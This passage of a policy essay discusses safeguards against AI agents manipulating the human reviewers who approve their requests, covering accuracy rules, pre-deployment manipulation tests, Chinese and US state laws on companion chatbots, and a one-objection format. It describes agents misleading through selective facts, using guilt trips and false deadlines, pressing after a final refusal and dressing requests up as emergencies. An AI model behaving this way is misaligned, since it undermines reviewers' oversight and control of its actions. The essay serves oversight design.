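Some safeguards change the agent itself. Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but a model can still mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention. An accuracy rule should therefore also require the agent to report the strongest evidence against its own request. Such a rule addresses persuasion. It is easy to write but hard to enforce, because someone has to know which facts are missing.

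Companies can also test an agent for manipulative behaviour before they give it any authority. Reviewers would correctly refuse some of the agent's requests, and the company would record how often the agent accepts the refusal and how often the reviewers change their minds. Counting guilt trips and false deadlines is not enough, because such tactics did not reliably predict successful manipulation in Google DeepMind's experiments. The company would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier updated the model.

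Limits on human-like design are harder to specify. Díaz and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the industry had no accepted standards for developing human-like features and that researchers had no standard way to evaluate them. They held focus groups with 30 American technology workers in late 2023 and found competing ideas of what "humanlike" meant. A contract that only bans "human-like behaviour" would therefore be harder to enforce than one that bans expressions of distress, claims of friendship and personal names.

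### Laws on human-like AI

China has the most detailed national rules discussed here. They took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that they cover services that offer the public continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating. Providers must not emotionally manipulate users into making unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. They must also assess a service's safety before launching it, and show reminders every two hours to users who seem dependent on it.

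The Chinese rules do not cover ordinary workplace oversight. Latham & Watkins reports that the rules expressly exclude work assistants without continuing emotional interaction, and that they probably don't cover services for a company's internal use.

By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force and that the other nine would take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. Most also add protections for children. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that another New York law, signed since then on 28 October, bans a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot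 interacts with someone under 18, starting on 1 January 2027.

These state laws also largely leave out the workplace. Washington's law defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions" (Mayer Brown, 2026). An agent that works with the same reviewer every day might meet that definition. But according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), both states exempt software used solely for business operations or productivity.

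Tobey and colleagues found that every law except Hawaii's has exceptions for business or other narrow uses. Hawaii's law probably does not cover an agent that only processes invoices either, because they do not list Hawaii among the five states whose laws cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation.

The boundary is less clear for software with several uses. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* points out that one chatbot may handle customer support and also hold broader conversations. An office assistant that helps with spreadsheets and comforts staff after a bad day might not count as "solely" a productivity tool. Even if the law covered such an assistant, it would do little for oversight, because a reviewer already knows that the agent is an AI, and rules about children and suicide do not address whether the agent should be able to argue for a payment.

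It would be worth adapting a Chinese rule that requires providers to end the service promptly when a user asks to leave, and forbids them from obstructing the exit by prolonging the interaction. This would forbid the attempts some companion apps make to keep users talking when they say goodbye. An equivalent workplace rule would require an agent to stop arguing once a reviewer has given a final refusal.

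### What a shield can also keep out

Shielding reviewers from manipulation can also keep true warnings from reaching them. In the contested-flags example, most of the agent's objections were justified. A second reviewer who never sees those objections may share the first reviewer's suspicions and refuse legitimate requests that a one-line explanation would have justified. If one of those requests was a payment for a hospital's oxygen supply, refusing it could do more harm than paying several fraudulent invoices.

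A company can reduce this drawback by letting the agent object once, in a fixed format. The agent could state one claim, where to check it, and what would happen if the refusal is wrong. The second reviewer could record a judgement before reading the objection, then read it and check the claim. This keeps the useful part of an objection and leaves out the pressure, although wrong information can mislead people even without pressure.

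Warnings that something is going wrong need a faster process than requests for permission. If an agent reports that a backup is failing, the data could be lost during a 24-hour cooling-off period. But exempting warnings from the delay gives a manipulative agent a reason to present its requests as emergencies. Stopping is not always safe either, as shown by the pilots who shut down a healthy engine because of a false alert. The faster process should therefore allow only reversible actions, such as pausing a job or making an extra copy of the data.

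If AI systems might have interests of their own, deleting every plea from an agent unread could mean ignoring a legitimate complaint. But a reviewer with a queue of invoices is badly placed to judge such a complaint. The company could send these messages to someone who has no part in the approval and can examine them without a deadline. The reviewer could then decide about the invoice on its merits.
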